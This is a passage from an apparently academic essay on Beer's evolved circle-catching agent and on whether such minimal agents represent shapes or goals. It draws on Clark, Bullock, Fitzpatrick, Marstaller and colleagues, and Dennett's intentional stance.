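In every trial, the agent first moves until the object is near the centre of its view, then swings back and forth beneath it as it falls. If the object is a circle, the swings get smaller until the agent stops underneath it. If it is a diamond, the agent makes a large movement away. The first half of the movement is much the same for both shapes. The paths diverge the second time the agent changes direction, when it moves back towards a circle but only pauses for a diamond before moving further off. Beer thinks the scanning probably accentuates the small differences between the two shapes, which the agent could hardly tell apart from a single snapshot early in the fall.

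He also held objects at fixed heights and let the agent move beneath them. When the object was 200 or 175 units away, the agent centred it whatever its shape. At 150, 125 and 100 units it scanned from side to side, faster for diamonds than for circles. At 75 units it centred the circle and avoided the diamond, and at 50 units it did the opposite.

Geometry explains much of this reversal. A diamond 75 units away spans the same angle as a circle 53 units away, and the agent avoids a circle held at about 53 units. Its response depends on how many rays the object crosses and how strongly it activates them, so a circle can resemble a more distant diamond. In normal trials the agent doesn't confuse the two, because the object falls at a fixed speed and is at a predictable height at each stage of the scan. Beer concludes that the network by itself does not "know" the difference between circles and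 diamonds, and that the distinction arises only when the network is coupled to its body and the falling objects.

The reversal is good evidence that the agent has no fixed preference for circles across all situations, but weaker evidence that its network has no information about shape in the situations it evolved for. Beer notes that an agent would not normally find an uncentred circle so close above it, because it would already have caught the circle by then. People also misjudge the size of objects when they cannot tell how far away they are, but this does not mean they have no idea of size.

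### Width and the category boundary

Beer chose this task because it resembles categorical perception, in which a creature sorts a continuous range of stimuli into separate classes. In the standard example, a listener hears speech sounds that vary smoothly between "ba" and "pa" as one or the other, and distinguishes two sounds better if they fall on opposite sides of the boundary.

To test the agent for categorical perception, Beer constructed shapes between the circle and the diamond, using a parameter α that runs from 0 for the circle to 1 for the diamond. He ran 1,000 trials for each of many values of α. The agent caught nearly all objects with a low α and avoided most with a high one, and the change came at about α = 0.3. It also treated two similar shapes most differently when they were near that boundary, as humans do.

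The one clear anomaly was near α = 0.85, where the shape is almost a diamond but the agent again caught a considerable share of the objects. The agent had evolved with only pure circles and diamonds, so mistakes with mixtures of the two are unsurprising, but this one became Beer's best clue to the mechanism.

He then asked which feature of the objects mattered. The circle fits exactly inside the diamond, so the diamond differs from it only by its corners, and the agent can see the left, right and bottom ones. Beer tested all eight combinations of these three corners. A corner on either side was enough to make the agent avoid the object, while the bottom corner made very little difference. This suggested that the agent was responding to width, which he confirmed with lines, wedges, ellipses and diamonds of various sizes. The boundary between catching and avoiding was at an average width of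 33.1 units, and the odd peak of catching was at 40.3.

In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, a student paper at MIT, Fitzpatrick repeated the evolution with the same kind of body and network. Beer's 1996 paper had speculated that the agents might separate smooth shapes from pointed ones, but every agent Fitzpatrick evolved used width. He called this a "hack" that the choice of dimensions allowed. When he made circles and diamonds equally wide, he had only limited success, and his best agent was not very reliable. Judging by its behaviour, the agent's purpose is therefore closer to "catch narrow things and avoid wide ones" than to anything about circles.

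### When the agent decides

If the agent makes a decision, there should be a time after which new information no longer changes the outcome. Beer looked for this time by turning a circle into a diamond, or a diamond into a circle, at later and later points in its fall and recording whether the agent caught or avoided the object.

With circles, a swap while the agent was first centring the object always affected the outcome, so the agent was not yet committed. During the first scan it was largely committed to catching, and a swap usually made no difference. During the later scans it was open to change again, except when it reversed direction. It became largely committed for good only near the final reversal. With diamonds, the agent was fairly committed to avoidance by the time it paused, but this commitment also wavered during the final scan.

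Beer concludes that the agent repeatedly makes and unmakes its decision, and that it makes little sense to say it has decided until it has nearly finished acting on the decision. Part of the effect could come from the method, because a swap withdraws evidence and also puts the agent in a situation that no ordinary trial produces, such as being midway through a circle-style scan under a diamond. Still, an agent that had stored a decision early on and then acted on it should have ignored later swaps.

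Fitzpatrick's agent came nearer to having a definite moment of decision. It responded to a change of shape only if the change came early enough, and later ignored it even with the object in full view. Fitzpatrick then gave each interneuron a brief artificial kick at different times. For three of the five, the kicks had little effect at any time. For the other two, a kick during one limited period was enough to make the agent treat a diamond as a circle. Beer's agent lacks a definite moment of decision, but evolution can also produce an agent that solves the same task and has one.

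### Two bundles of trajectories

Beer's coupled system has sixteen state variables: the states of the fourteen neurons, the object's height and its horizontal position relative to the agent. No one can picture a path through sixteen dimensions, so Beer plotted three quantities at a time until he found a clear view. That view used the object's height (from the environment), its horizontal position (from the body) and the output of interneuron 9 (from the nervous system).

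In this view, the 24 trials start as a line of points and soon gather into two bundles, one for objects that started on the left and one for objects that started on the right. As the object falls, the agent scans back and forth and the bundles wind around each other, crossing each time the agent passes beneath the object.

In circle trials, the bundles cross three times. They merge where they would have crossed a fourth time, then both follow the path that the system takes when an object falls from directly above, and the agent catches the circle. In diamond trials, the bundles cross twice and then separate, and the agent ends up far to one side or the other.

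Between these extremes, the bundles unwound as Beer increased α. Each crossing happened earlier in the fall, and more and more trajectories missed the final merger, until at α = 0.5 all of them did. At α = 0.8 the bundles began to merge again, at the third crossing, which accounted for the odd peak of catching.

The pattern implied something that Beer had not yet tested. If wider objects kept unwinding the bundles, then objects even wider than the diamond should cause mergers at the second crossing and then at the first, and the agent should catch them. He tried diamonds up to 100 units wide and found both of the additional peaks:

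| Width of the object | Where the bundles merge | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to about 33 | Fourth crossing | Catches it |
| Around 40 | Third crossing | Often catches it |
| About 47.7 to 54.5 | Second crossing | Often catches it |
| From about 59 upwards | First crossing | Catches it more and more often |

Between these ranges the agent mostly avoids the object. If its goal were to catch circles, or even narrow objects, nobody would expect it to catch a diamond 51 units wide and avoid one 42 units wide. Someone could explain any one peak as a flaw in an internal width detector, but would need a separate flaw for each. The unwinding bundles account for all the peaks, and Beer predicted two of them in advance. However, the peaks are probably specific to this agent. Fitzpatrick's agent was drawn to objects about 20 to 30 units wide and avoided all the other widths he tried.

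### A system that never settles

The whole discrimination takes place, in Beer's words, "on an extended transient of the coupled system". The object's height changes constantly as it falls, so the coupled system can neither come to rest nor repeat itself. It therefore has no attractor in the sense of a resting state or a cycle, and circle and diamond trials do not settle into separate basins of attraction.

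The description still fails if we leave out the height and ask only whether the agent settles under the object. The agent's inputs depend on the height, so the rules that govern its movement change throughout the trial. It may leave a position where it would have stayed a moment earlier, as the experiment with objects held still shows. The paths of the circle trials do converge, so the agent has equifinality, meaning that it can start in many places and still end up under the circle. But they converge only for a limited time, because the trial ends when the object lands.

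The attractors in Beer's analysis belong to a smaller system, the neural circuit with its input held constant. If the object stayed at one point in the agent's view however the agent moved, like the lamp on a pole attached to Agent A, the signals from the seven rays would never change and the fourteen neurons would settle into a resting state. Beer found that the circuit has only resting states under these conditions, and no cycles. For some positions of the object it has more than one resting state, and its earlier state determines which one it reaches.

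Each of these resting states produces a particular velocity. Beer could therefore map the velocity that the agent would finally adopt if an object were held still at each point in its view. He drew one of these maps, called steady-state velocity fields, for circles and one for diamonds.

### Velocity fields and neural lag

The map has three main kinds of region. In the centring regions, the final velocity would bring the object closer to the midline of the agent's view, and in the avoidance regions it would take the object further away. The third kind is a resting zone in the middle, where the object is low and nearly overhead and the final velocity is zero.

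As a circle falls, it first passes through a centring region, where the agent moves to bring it to the middle. The neurons respond with a delay, which Beer calls "neuronal inertia", so the agent is still moving when the circle reaches the midline, and it overshoots. The circle is now in the centring region on the other side, so the agent turns back and overshoots again. The map and the delay together produce this scanning, and no part of the network has to generate a rhythm. When Beer reduced the inertia by making the interneurons respond faster, the agent was much worse at telling circles from diamonds.

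At the fourth crossing, the circle enters the resting zone and the agent has little inertia left. The zone does not push the agent in either direction, so it stays under the circle.

In the map for diamonds, the avoidance regions in the lower half are much larger and reach much higher. After the first scan they push the agent away from the midline. At the second reversal, where a circle would be in a centring region, a diamond passes through the top of an avoidance region, and the agent pauses instead of turning back. A centring region then pushes it inwards once more, but the large avoidance region pushes it out for good.

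An object's width determines how many rays it crosses at each height. The resting zone begins where a centred object is wide enough to touch the five central rays. If the rays are five degrees apart, this happens about 85 units above the agent for a circle and 120 for a diamond, and each extra unit of width raises the top of the zone by about 2.8 units. Beer used this relation to put numbers on his prediction. In normal catches, the fourth crossing occurred on average 13.6 units below the top of the zone, so he calculated how wide an object would have to be for the zone to reach equally far above the third, second or first crossing. The results were fairly close to the widths at which the extra peaks began.

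The rays also help explain why the agent centres a diamond held 50 units away but avoids a circle there. All seven rays touch the diamond even when the agent is nearly eight units off centre, and the network produces no movement when all seven are active. All seven touch the circle only when the agent is within about two units of the centre, so a small overshoot takes the agent into an avoidance region.

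The maps do not explain everything, since some trajectories enter the resting zone and leave it again. Beer compared four trials in which the object entered the zone: a circle correctly caught, a circle wrongly avoided, a diamond correctly avoided and a diamond wrongly caught. In all four, the circuit was heading towards a resting state with zero velocity while the object was in the zone. In both catches, it reached that state. In the correct avoidance, the diamond was in the zone so briefly that the circuit's state hardly changed. In the wrong avoidance, the neurons were in a slightly different state when the circle entered the zone, and the agent moved off before they could settle.

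The same place on the map thus led to different behaviour because the neurons were in different states on arrival. Beer attributes the agent's errors in general to such mistiming, in which its internal state gets out of step with the velocity field. He could also explain the swapping experiment, in which changing a circle into a diamond replaces one velocity field with the other. The result depends on the object's position and the state of the neurons at that moment.

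A steady-state map works best when the agent settles much faster than its inputs change, but this agent settles at a speed similar to that of its changing inputs. Beer accepts that this limits his method. In such a system, each movement soon changes the next input, so an explanation in terms of separate parts is limited.

### The circuit that stops the scan

The last part of the analysis traces the velocity fields to individual connections. Of the five interneurons, numbered 8 to 12, number 10 is inactive most of the time. When Beer removed it, the agent's score for avoiding diamonds fell only from 99.38% to 99.18%, but its score for catching circles fell from 95.08% to 88.77%. Beer left it out of the rest of the analysis, although it has a small but important effect at one point in the circle trials. Vasu and Izquierdo's results also suggest that such a task requires fewer than five interneurons.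 Their networks used neurons that fire in discrete spikes, and networks with two interneurons evolved to solve the task as reliably as networks with six.

The other four interneurons form two mirror-image pairs. Interneurons 8 and 12 respond mainly to objects on their own side of the view, and 9 and 11 to objects on the opposite side. Each of the four pushes the agent away from the interneuron's own side by exciting one motor neuron and inhibiting the other. Beer added up the velocities that the four would produce separately, and the total closely matched the velocity field for the whole agent.

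The resting zone arises because the sensory neurons excite some interneurons and inhibit others. When an object crosses the five central rays or all seven, the inhibition outweighs the excitation and all four interneurons are off. The two motor neurons then receive equal signals, and the agent stops. The interneurons also inhibit one another, so usually only one is active at a time. As an object that starts on the right falls, they become active in the order 11, 12, 9, 8, 11, 9, 12.

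Interneuron 9 produces the scans from left to right. In the earlier scans it stays active until the object has moved well into the right half of the view, where sensory neurons 5, 6 and 7 inhibit it. In the last scan of a circle trial it shuts down sooner. Beer traced this to interneuron 12, which becomes active as the object nears the midline and strongly inhibits interneuron 9. Interneuron 12 also pushes the motor neurons in the opposite direction, which brakes the movement already under way.

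If this was right, cutting the connection from neuron 12 to neuron 9 at that moment should keep the agent from stopping. Beer cut it just as the circle entered the resting zone. Neuron 9 stayed active for about as long as in the earlier scans, and the agent went past the circle and then moved away from it. The movement looked much like the normal avoidance of a diamond, but came one scan later.

This is strong evidence that the connection helps stop the agent under a circle. It does not show that interneuron 12 signals "circle" or that the connection holds the instruction to catch. Interneuron 12 is also active at other points in the trial, when it has other effects. Cutting the connection lets a scan run on for too long, and the existing velocity field then carries the agent away. Beer compares categorization with juggling, in which one mistimed toss can ruin the pattern although no single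 toss contains it. He holds that disrupting an element can show at most that it has a role in the dynamics, not that it represents anything.

### Why Beer found no representation

Beer looked for the internal states required by a traditional explanation, in which the agent detects whether the object is a circle, decides what to do and then carries out the decision. He found no interneuron that detected circles or corners. The interneurons were active several times in both kinds of trial and in various circumstances. He also found no state that corresponded to the decision to catch or avoid, which fits the results of the swapping experiment. The agent's behaviour did depend on width, but Beer saw no evidence that any combination of interneuron activity represented width.

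He argues that we expect such states only because we describe the task as "deciding" to "approach" "circles" and assume that something in the machinery corresponds to each word. In his account, an input disturbs a system that is already in motion, rather than informing the agent about the world, and what the system does next depends on its state at the time. Evolution has adjusted the system to amplify the small sensory differences between circles and diamonds. If Beer had selected agents for catching both shapes, evolution would have had to suppress those differences.

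Beer thought it "highly unlikely" that any such challenge could definitively disprove the theory that minds use representations, because the word "representation" is so malleable.

Beer also partly accepted the objection that the task is too easy to test the theory. The object is in view for most of the trial, and the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio had argued that representations matter most in "representation-hungry" tasks, where a creature must deal with something absent or abstract. Beer replied that the agent's behaviour depends on its changing internal state as well as on the object, and that he had begun work on tasks that require short-term memory.

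Beer's evidence that the agent lacks certain internal states is strongest for the goal. He explained the agent's movements using four interneurons, their lag and the rays, which leaves little for a stored destination to explain. The symmetry of the network explains why the agent stops directly below a circle, and the avoidance regions explain why it leaves a diamond without aiming at any particular spot. The case against a detector in any single neuron also looks solid, because he could examine all five interneurons.

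The case against a representation of width is weaker. The rays can affect the motor neurons only through the interneurons, so if the agent treats wide and narrow objects differently, the activity of the interneurons must at some point differ with width. The paper describes no systematic attempt to recover the width from their joint activity. Fitzpatrick looked for a combined code in his own agent and found none, but he noticed that the activity of every interneuron correlated with width. For the two interneurons that mattered most, the correlation lasted only a limited time, and if the object started on the other side, a different pair took over. He thought this was too unstable to be called a representation and preferred to "call a bifurcation a bifurcation". But the same activity carries information about width and determines what the agent does, so someone else could call it a representation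 that is brief and moves between interneurons.

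## The view that such agents represent what matters to their task

Many cognitive scientists would say that Beer looked for too simple a representation in his circle-catcher, such as a single neuron that stands for "circle", and so missed brief representations of width spread across several neurons. Their case is stronger for tasks where, unlike in Beer's, the object is out of view when the agent has to act on it.

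### Absent and abstract things

Clark and Toribio made the best-known argument of this kind in their 1994 paper *Doing Without Representing?* They accepted that an agent in continuous contact with something may not need to represent it. A robot that follows a wall, for example, can steer by sensing the wall. But people also respond to things they cannot sense. Someone who buys a smoke alarm is responding to a fire that has not happened and may never happen. On their argument, something inside the buyer has to stand in for the fire, since the fire itself cannot affect the buyer.

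The argument also covers properties that are present but abstract, such as value. A burglar takes a gold ring, a stamp album and a signed cricket bat, and leaves a brass ring, a photograph album and an ordinary bat. The things he takes have no colour, shape or weight in common, and each resembles something he leaves. To pick out what is valuable, he must respond in the same way to things that look very different, and in different ways to things that look similar. Clark and Toribio think this requires an inner state that corresponds to value rather than to any particular appearance.

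Dynamicists reply that an agent needs only an internal state to act without a present stimulus, and that this state need not be a representation. The reply is less convincing if one particular object caused the state, the state varies with where that object was, and the state then guides the agent there. Such a state stands in for the absent object. A dynamicist can still refuse to call it a representation, but the remaining disagreement seems to be mostly about the word.

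The argument from absence supports a goal representation only where nothing the agent can sense leads it to the end state. An end state that the agent has not reached does not exist yet, but that alone does not mean the agent needs a stand-in for it. Agent A's resting place beside the lamp does not exist until the agent gets there, and Agent A needs no stand-in for it because the lamp's light leads it there. The argument may apply to a swallow that gathers mud for a nest it has not built, but it does not apply to the circle-catcher.

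According to Brancazio and Meyer, Beer's programme began as a response to Clark and Toribio. His early agents could distinguish gaps they would fit through from gaps they would not, apparently without representations. But an animal with the same behaviour may produce it in a different way.

### Knowing that one has made a mistake

Clark returned to the question in his commentary on Beer's 2003 paper. He agreed that habits, the mechanics of the body and what a person knows interact constantly in producing an action, and that the science therefore needs a framework that covers them together. But he doubted that it should treat them all alike.

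Clark's example is a faulty toilet with a sign that reads "Do Not Flush". We read the sign, understand it, and flush anyway. A child playing Beer's task as a video game might likewise start towards a diamond, know at once that this was wrong, and be unable to stop. In both cases, the body does something the person knows is wrong. Clark suggests that one of the strands leading to the action involves a mental representation of the goal, such as not flushing, and that this strand was real even though the others overrode it.

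Beer's agent cannot show this gap between judgement and action, because it uses the same few neurons to tell the shapes apart and to move. Its movements are the only evidence of its judgement. People seem to have several interacting subsystems, some used more for fluent movement and others more for planning and judgement. Clark also used the gap to explain how representing something wrongly differs from merely behaving badly, since an agent can be right about the world and still do the wrong thing.

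Clark made a related objection to Beer's swapping experiment, in which the agent appeared to decide only when it had almost finished acting. Beer counted a decision as made once it had become irreversible. But people often decide firmly and later change their minds, sometimes without new information, and Clark saw no reason to deny that they had decided the first time. This seems right about people, but it matters less for the circle-catcher, since Beer found no state in it that corresponded to a decision.

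Clark's example does not show that every mismatch between signal and movement involves a stored goal. Suppose a strong wind blows Agent A away from the lamp. Its sensors still register more light on the lamp's side, so its inner signal does not match its movement, yet the agent contains no target. The person who has flushed the toilet can also use the mismatch, by saying "I shouldn't have done that" or by taking more care next time. This requires keeping hold of the intended outcome while doing something else, and it is hard to see how the person could do that without a state that stands for the outcome. So the case for a goal representation is good here, but it rests on the person's ability to notice and use the error.

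Clark thought that such representations need not be in the brain. A person can keep track of a target number on their fingers or on paper, and he thought a mixture of neural, bodily and environmental resources might represent a goal in the same way. He admitted that he might seem to be "moving the goalposts", from tasks with absent objects to agents that can diagnose their own errors, but defended this as the way to find out how far dynamical explanations scale up. He asked whether researchers studying an agent that really knew the difference between circles and diamonds would still find no inner state that coded for that difference.

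Beer's paper allows a positive answer, because it describes cognition as one of many resources an agent can draw on. He could accept that the child playing the video game represents a goal and still deny that the circle-catcher does. Clark's objection therefore limits what follows from Beer's analysis but does not cast doubt on the analysis.

### Whether a dynamical analysis would reveal a representation

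In *Making Room for Representation*, another commentary in the same issue of *Adaptive Behavior*, Bullock (2003) pointed out that Beer's failure to find representations is informative only if his method could have found them. A description of a chess program in terms of atomic collisions would not mention chess pieces, even though the program represents them. If a dynamical description leaves out representations in the same way, it would contain none whether or not the agent had them.

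Bullock hoped the method was neutral and could in principle uncover even a language-like code inside an agent. But he thought Beer expected representations to be too easy to recognise. Beer looked for inner states that correspond fairly directly to the objects and relations in our description of the task. An agent's representations might instead correspond, perhaps in a complicated way, to features that matter to its mechanism and that we have no word for.

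Dynamical analysis can reveal a stored goal, at least in a system with two variables. In the version of Agent B whose destination depends on the state of a remembering neuron, the analysis would find both attractors. It would also show that a pulse of input to the neuron can change where the agent settles, while pushing the agent itself does not. From this, a researcher could tell that the neuron's state sets the destination. A researcher could more easily miss a stored goal in a network of fourteen neurons with a distributed code.

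Bullock also thought a cognitive science must go beyond a list of equations and explain why the agent's behaviour looks meaningful, or "why it is cognition rather than just motion". De Pinedo and Noble made a similar point in *Mind/body problems?*, though they agreed with Beer that the agent contains nothing like a representation of a circle. On their reading, Beer assumed that words such as "knowledge" and "meaning" must either refer to internal representations or be dropped from the science. They urged him to go further by keeping the words and applying them to the coupled system of agent and world.

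Their main evidence is that Beer himself has to call the agent a circle-catcher and diamond-avoider before any of the mathematics makes sense. They doubted that a reader with only the equations could ever work out that all this complexity served to catch circles. They have a point, but the description is a poor guide to the mechanism, since the "diamond-avoider" often catches very wide diamonds. The label describes what Beer selected the agent to do and how it usually behaves under the conditions of selection.

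### A neuron for diamonds

Fitzpatrick repeated Beer's evolutionary experiment to answer two questions Beer had posed in 1996, whether the agent contains circle and diamond detectors and whether it uses representation in any meaningful sense. He evolved populations of 100 networks for several thousand generations. He describes the outermost rays as 30 degrees either side of vertical, which gives his agents a wider view than the agent Beer analysed in 2003.

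Because networks of this kind with more than two neurons are hard to analyse directly, he first experimented on the agent's behaviour. He gave one ray the signal for the opposite shape from the other six and checked whether this changed the outcome. Only two rays had much effect. When the object started on the right, these were the rightmost ray and the one just left of centre.

As the agent moves towards the object, the object crosses its view from right to left. A diamond is wide enough to touch both rays at once, but a circle leaves the rightmost ray before reaching the other, so there is a gap between the two signals. By changing the length of this gap, Fitzpatrick could shift the agent from full attraction to full avoidance. When he removed the distance information by reducing the rays to on-off signals, the agent discriminated as before and only became a little less efficient at catching.

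This finding supports the representational view more than Fitzpatrick allowed. An agent that responds to the length of a gap must keep some trace of when the gap began, so its neurons hold information about an event that has already ended. In this very limited sense the agent acts on something absent, although the slowness of its neurons might be enough to leave that trace.

Fitzpatrick looked for an encoding of the object's shape in the neurons. The obvious differences between circle and diamond trials appeared late, and they resulted from the agent's distance from the object rather than causing it. He found no combined code either, and concluded, in agreement with Beer, that agents can do the task without representation "in the conventional sense".

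But he mentions in a footnote that, in one of the agents he evolved, a neuron did go high when a diamond was present and low when a circle was. He does not say when during the fall the neuron changed. If it changed early, this agent had a diamond detector, but a late change might only have reflected that the agent had already moved away, like the late differences in his main agent.

Fitzpatrick argued that even such a neuron would not settle whether the agent has a representation, because a representation must be for someone. He could not identify a satisfactory user inside the agent, and he was wary of placing a little person in the head to read the signals. That standard seems too strict. In Bechtel's account of the steam governor, the valve uses the arm angle, so a user need not be a little person. If the motor neurons move the agent away whenever the diamond neuron is high, they use its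 signal in the same sense.

His results are compatible with what Beer found in his own agent, but they undermine any general claim that evolution produces agents without detectors for this task. Much the same task and network can produce one agent with a neuron that tracks the shape and another in which no one has found such a neuron, so researchers have to examine each agent separately.

### Measuring what a brain adds to its senses

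Researchers have so far relied on their own judgement to decide whether a state counts as a representation. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, tried to replace this judgement with a measurement. They define representation as the information about relevant features of the environment that an agent's internal states hold beyond what its sensors provide. The last condition excludes devices like a camera, whose memory matches the scene very well but only because it copies what came through the lens.

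Their measure, R, uses Shannon's entropy, H, which is the uncertainty about a variable. For a variable with outcomes of probability p, H is the sum of −p log₂ p over the outcomes, in units called bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit and a coin with two heads has zero. If E is the state of the environment, S the state of the sensors and M the internal state, then

$$R = I(E:M) - I(E:M:S) = H(E\,|\,S) - H(E\,|\,S,M)$$

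Here I(E:M) is the information that the environment and internal state share, and I(E:M:S) is the part of it that the sensors also share. The right-hand form is the uncertainty about the environment that remains when we know the sensors, minus the uncertainty that remains when we also know the internal state.

Suppose a block will land at position 1 or position 2, with equal chances, so that E has one bit of entropy. Four simple agents then have these values:

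| What the sensors show | What the internal state holds | I(E:M) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| The landing place | A copy of the sensor reading | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing | The landing place, from an earlier look | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | The landing place, right three times in four | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Only whether the block is above the agent | Where the agent itself stands, at random | 0 | 1 |

The first agent is the camera, and R is zero as intended. The second has a perfect memory, and the third has an unreliable one that leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the block. The third agent can misrepresent the block's position, and Marstaller and colleagues regard the possibility of error as a mark of representation.

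The last agent is a problem for the measure. Its internal state records only its own position, which is unrelated to where the block will land. But an observer who combines that record with the sensor reading can work out exactly where the block will land, so R is a full bit. R can therefore include both information that the internal state holds about the environment by itself and information that appears only when someone combines the internal state with the sensor reading. It does not measure whether the agent ever combines them.

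### Networks that catch small blocks

Marstaller and colleagues tested the measure on a variant of Beer's task. A block two or four units wide falls diagonally through a 20-by-20 grid in 20 steps, and the agent on the bottom row must touch small blocks and avoid large ones. The agent moves at most one unit per step. It has two sensors on the left and two on the right, with a blind spot two units wide between the pairs. A small block over the two left-hand sensors gives the same reading as a large one that also covers the blind spot, and five of the eight possible readings are ambiguous in this way. Marstaller and colleagues report that an agent needs memory to solve the task, since it must compare readings from at least two moments.

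They evolved two kinds of network, each with four sensor nodes, ten hidden nodes and two motor nodes. One was an artificial neural network, in which connected nodes pass on weighted sums squashed into the range from −1 to 1, and evolution could change the wiring as well as the weights. The other, called a Markov brain, has nodes that are either on or off, and evolved logic gates determine their next states. For each kind, they ran evolution 200 times for 10,000 generations, with 100 networks per generation. They scored every network on all 80 combinations of starting position, size and direction.

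To calculate R, they reduced the environment to four questions, each with two possible answers: whether any sensor detects the block, whether the block is to the agent's left or right, whether it is large or small, and whether it is moving left or right. They chose these questions themselves and acknowledged that the choice reflects what experimenters consider important.

Average R and average performance rose over the generations in both kinds of network, and Markov brains reached higher values of both. Markov brains performed perfectly in 18 of the 200 runs, whereas the best neural network made 77 correct decisions out of 80. At the end of the runs, Markov brains with higher R also tended to perform better, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Among the neural networks the correlation was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

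The second result, that good neural networks had no more R than poor ones, weakens the claim that R explains success. In an earlier experiment with neural networks whose wiring was fixed, R stayed roughly constant while performance improved. Marstaller and colleagues suspect that such networks form memories less easily than logic gates do. This matters for Beer's agents, whose networks also pass weighted sums through a squashing function, although their neurons have time constants that can supply some memory.

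The measurement may explain part of the gap between the two kinds of network. The hidden nodes of the neural networks take graded values, which the researchers converted to 0 or 1 before calculating R. They argued that this introduces no bias, which would be true with fine enough steps. However, a single cut at zero is very coarse, and discarding detail from the internal state can lower R but never raise it. A neural network might therefore hold information in its graded values that the calculation missed.

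The researchers also found that the internal states held more information about the environment one step earlier than about the present, and more again about two steps earlier, but less about three. They take this as evidence of memory, which seems fair. But the block's size and direction stay the same throughout a trial, so the increase must come from the two features that change, which are whether the sensors detected the block and which side it was on. The networks appear to keep a short record of recent contact with the block, which is less than an internal model of it.

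### From information to use

An internal state may carry information about a block without the agent using it as a stand-in for the block. Marstaller and colleagues had some evidence that their agents did use such states. In Markov brains, the motors at first became more predictable from the sensor reading one step earlier, then less predictable over later generations. These networks are deterministic, so whatever the latest reading did not determine must have come from the previous states of the hidden nodes or motors, including any earlier readings stored there. They concluded that internal states increasingly drive the behaviour and that R measures genuine representations. In the neural networks, however, the motors became slightly more predictable from the sensors.

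Even for the Markov brains, the conclusion needs another step, because the states that drive the motors need not be the ones that carry the information counted in R. The calculation also counts the motor nodes as internal states. If an agent's motors simply reacted to the previous sensor reading, their state would record that reading. Two successive readings give more information about a moving block than one, so this agent would have a positive R with no memory except the delay in its own response.

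The best-documented Markov brain shows how hard it is to go further. Only six of its ten hidden nodes affected anything. The researchers wrote the network out as eight logical rules, one for each of these six nodes and each of the two motors. Some nodes held information mainly about one feature of the block, some about several, and some read the motors, which gave the agent a sense of its own movement. The researchers still called such designs opaque, because nobody can tell from the rules how the network solves the task. They proposed R for studying networks that resist ordinary analysis, and it does show where to look.

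To show that an agent uses information, a researcher would have to change the information and see whether the behaviour changes to match. For example, one could replace the internal state for a left-moving block with the state for a right-moving one in the middle of a trial. If the agent then went to where a right-moving block would land, it would be using the state as a stand-in for the direction. Marstaller and colleagues forced single nodes permanently on or off to find out which ones mattered, but this shows only that a node contributes something. Fitzpatrick's brief kicks to two interneurons come closer, since they made his agent treat a diamond as a circle, but a kick large enough to change the agent's response need not resemble anything the neuron does when a circle is present.

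### The block and the goal

Suppose an experiment of this kind showed that an evolved network used an internal state as a stand-in for the block's size and direction. The network would then represent the block, in a reasonable sense of the word, but that would not show that it represented a goal.

None of the four questions Marstaller and colleagues used concerns the outcome the agent was selected to bring about. They write that what a system represents depends on its goals, but in their experiment the goal appears only in the scoring program, which rewards the networks for catching small blocks and avoiding large ones. If they had rewarded the opposite, the networks would have needed the same information about size and direction. Two networks could therefore have the same R and opposite purposes. They would differ in how their internal states lead to movement, which is where dynamicists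 have said to look for purposes.

If we tried to repair the measure by adding the agent's eventual stopping place to the description of the environment, a high value for how much information the internal state carries about that place would still be weak evidence of a stored destination. Any internal state that affects the agent's movement is likely to carry some information about where it will stop, including the state of an agent partway through reacting to a lamp.

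## The view that an observer ascribes the goal

On a third view of goal-directed behaviour, a system's purpose always comes from an observer, and a goal is part of the description that the observer adopts. The system's dynamics limit which descriptions fit but don't determine a single one. Marstaller and colleagues were in the observer's position, because they knew what their networks were for only from having written the scoring program.

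### The intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked how a person playing chess against a computer could predict its moves. From the physical stance, the player would use the laws of nature to work out what every component would do. From the design stance, he would follow the program's instructions and assume that the machine worked as built. Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complicated for either method. The player did better to assume that the computer wanted to win and knew where the pieces stood, and then look for its best move. Dennett called this the intentional stance.

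He had defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour someone can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, so a thing is an intentional system only in relation to a person trying to predict it. He thought it was misplaced to worry about whether the computer really has them. The choice of stance is practical, and the same computer can be an opponent to its player, a design to its programmer and a physical object to the person repairing it.

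Dennett expected the stance to work wherever design or natural selection has made a system good at something. He imagined explorers on a distant planet who find unfamiliar creatures, work out what they need to survive and reproduce, assume that they are good at getting it, and ascribe beliefs and desires to match. Beliefs and desires have to be ascribed together, since a mouse that runs away from cheese might dislike cheese or believe there is a cat behind it. Dennett allowed these ascriptions to rest only on the needs of survival, regularities in behaviour, and the assumption of good design.

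Beer's circle-catcher suits this treatment well. An observer who assumes that it wants to be under circles and away from diamonds will predict most ordinary trials correctly without knowing anything about its neurons, but will mispredict some trials with wider diamonds. Dennett acknowledged that predictions from the intentional stance fail where the design has weaknesses. To explain those failures, the observer has to change stance and study the mechanism, as Beer did.

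This view need not treat goals as mere fictions. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett defended a middle position by comparing beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody could find a chair's centre of gravity by sawing the chair open, but there is a right answer about where it is, and anyone who gets it wrong will make false predictions about when the chair tips over. He noted that some critics objected that centres of gravity are obviously useful fictions, and others that they are obviously real. A more important weakness here is that a chair has exactly one centre of gravity, whereas several goals may fit the same behaviour equally well.

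### Behaving as if there were a goal

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) gives a mathematical answer to the question of how many goals can fit one behaviour. It belongs to a research programme on "as-if" agency, which studies what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent and leaves open whether the system is one in some deeper sense.

They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of sensor readings, but nothing about its insides. The theorist looks for an imaginary environment, and an event that counts as success in it, such that no other behaviour would make success more likely to happen at least once. If he finds one, he can consistently describe the system as believing that it lives in that environment and trying to bring about the success. The imaginary environment need not resemble the real one.

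McGregor and colleagues showed that for every deterministic system there is an environment in which its behaviour is the single best one. In that environment, even the smallest departure from what the system does permanently rules out success. A rock lying in a field can then be described as a perfect agent that believes it must never move. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

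They described this as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because it rules out an attractive test for agency. Every deterministic system behaves optimally for some goal, so finding such a goal does not show that a system is an agent. McGregor and colleagues agreed that the rock's belief is useless to ascribe, but their framework gives no way to rank it below a sensible ascription. They suspected that a theory of agents with limited memory and computing power might eventually provide a way to do so.

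### Conant and Ashby's regulators

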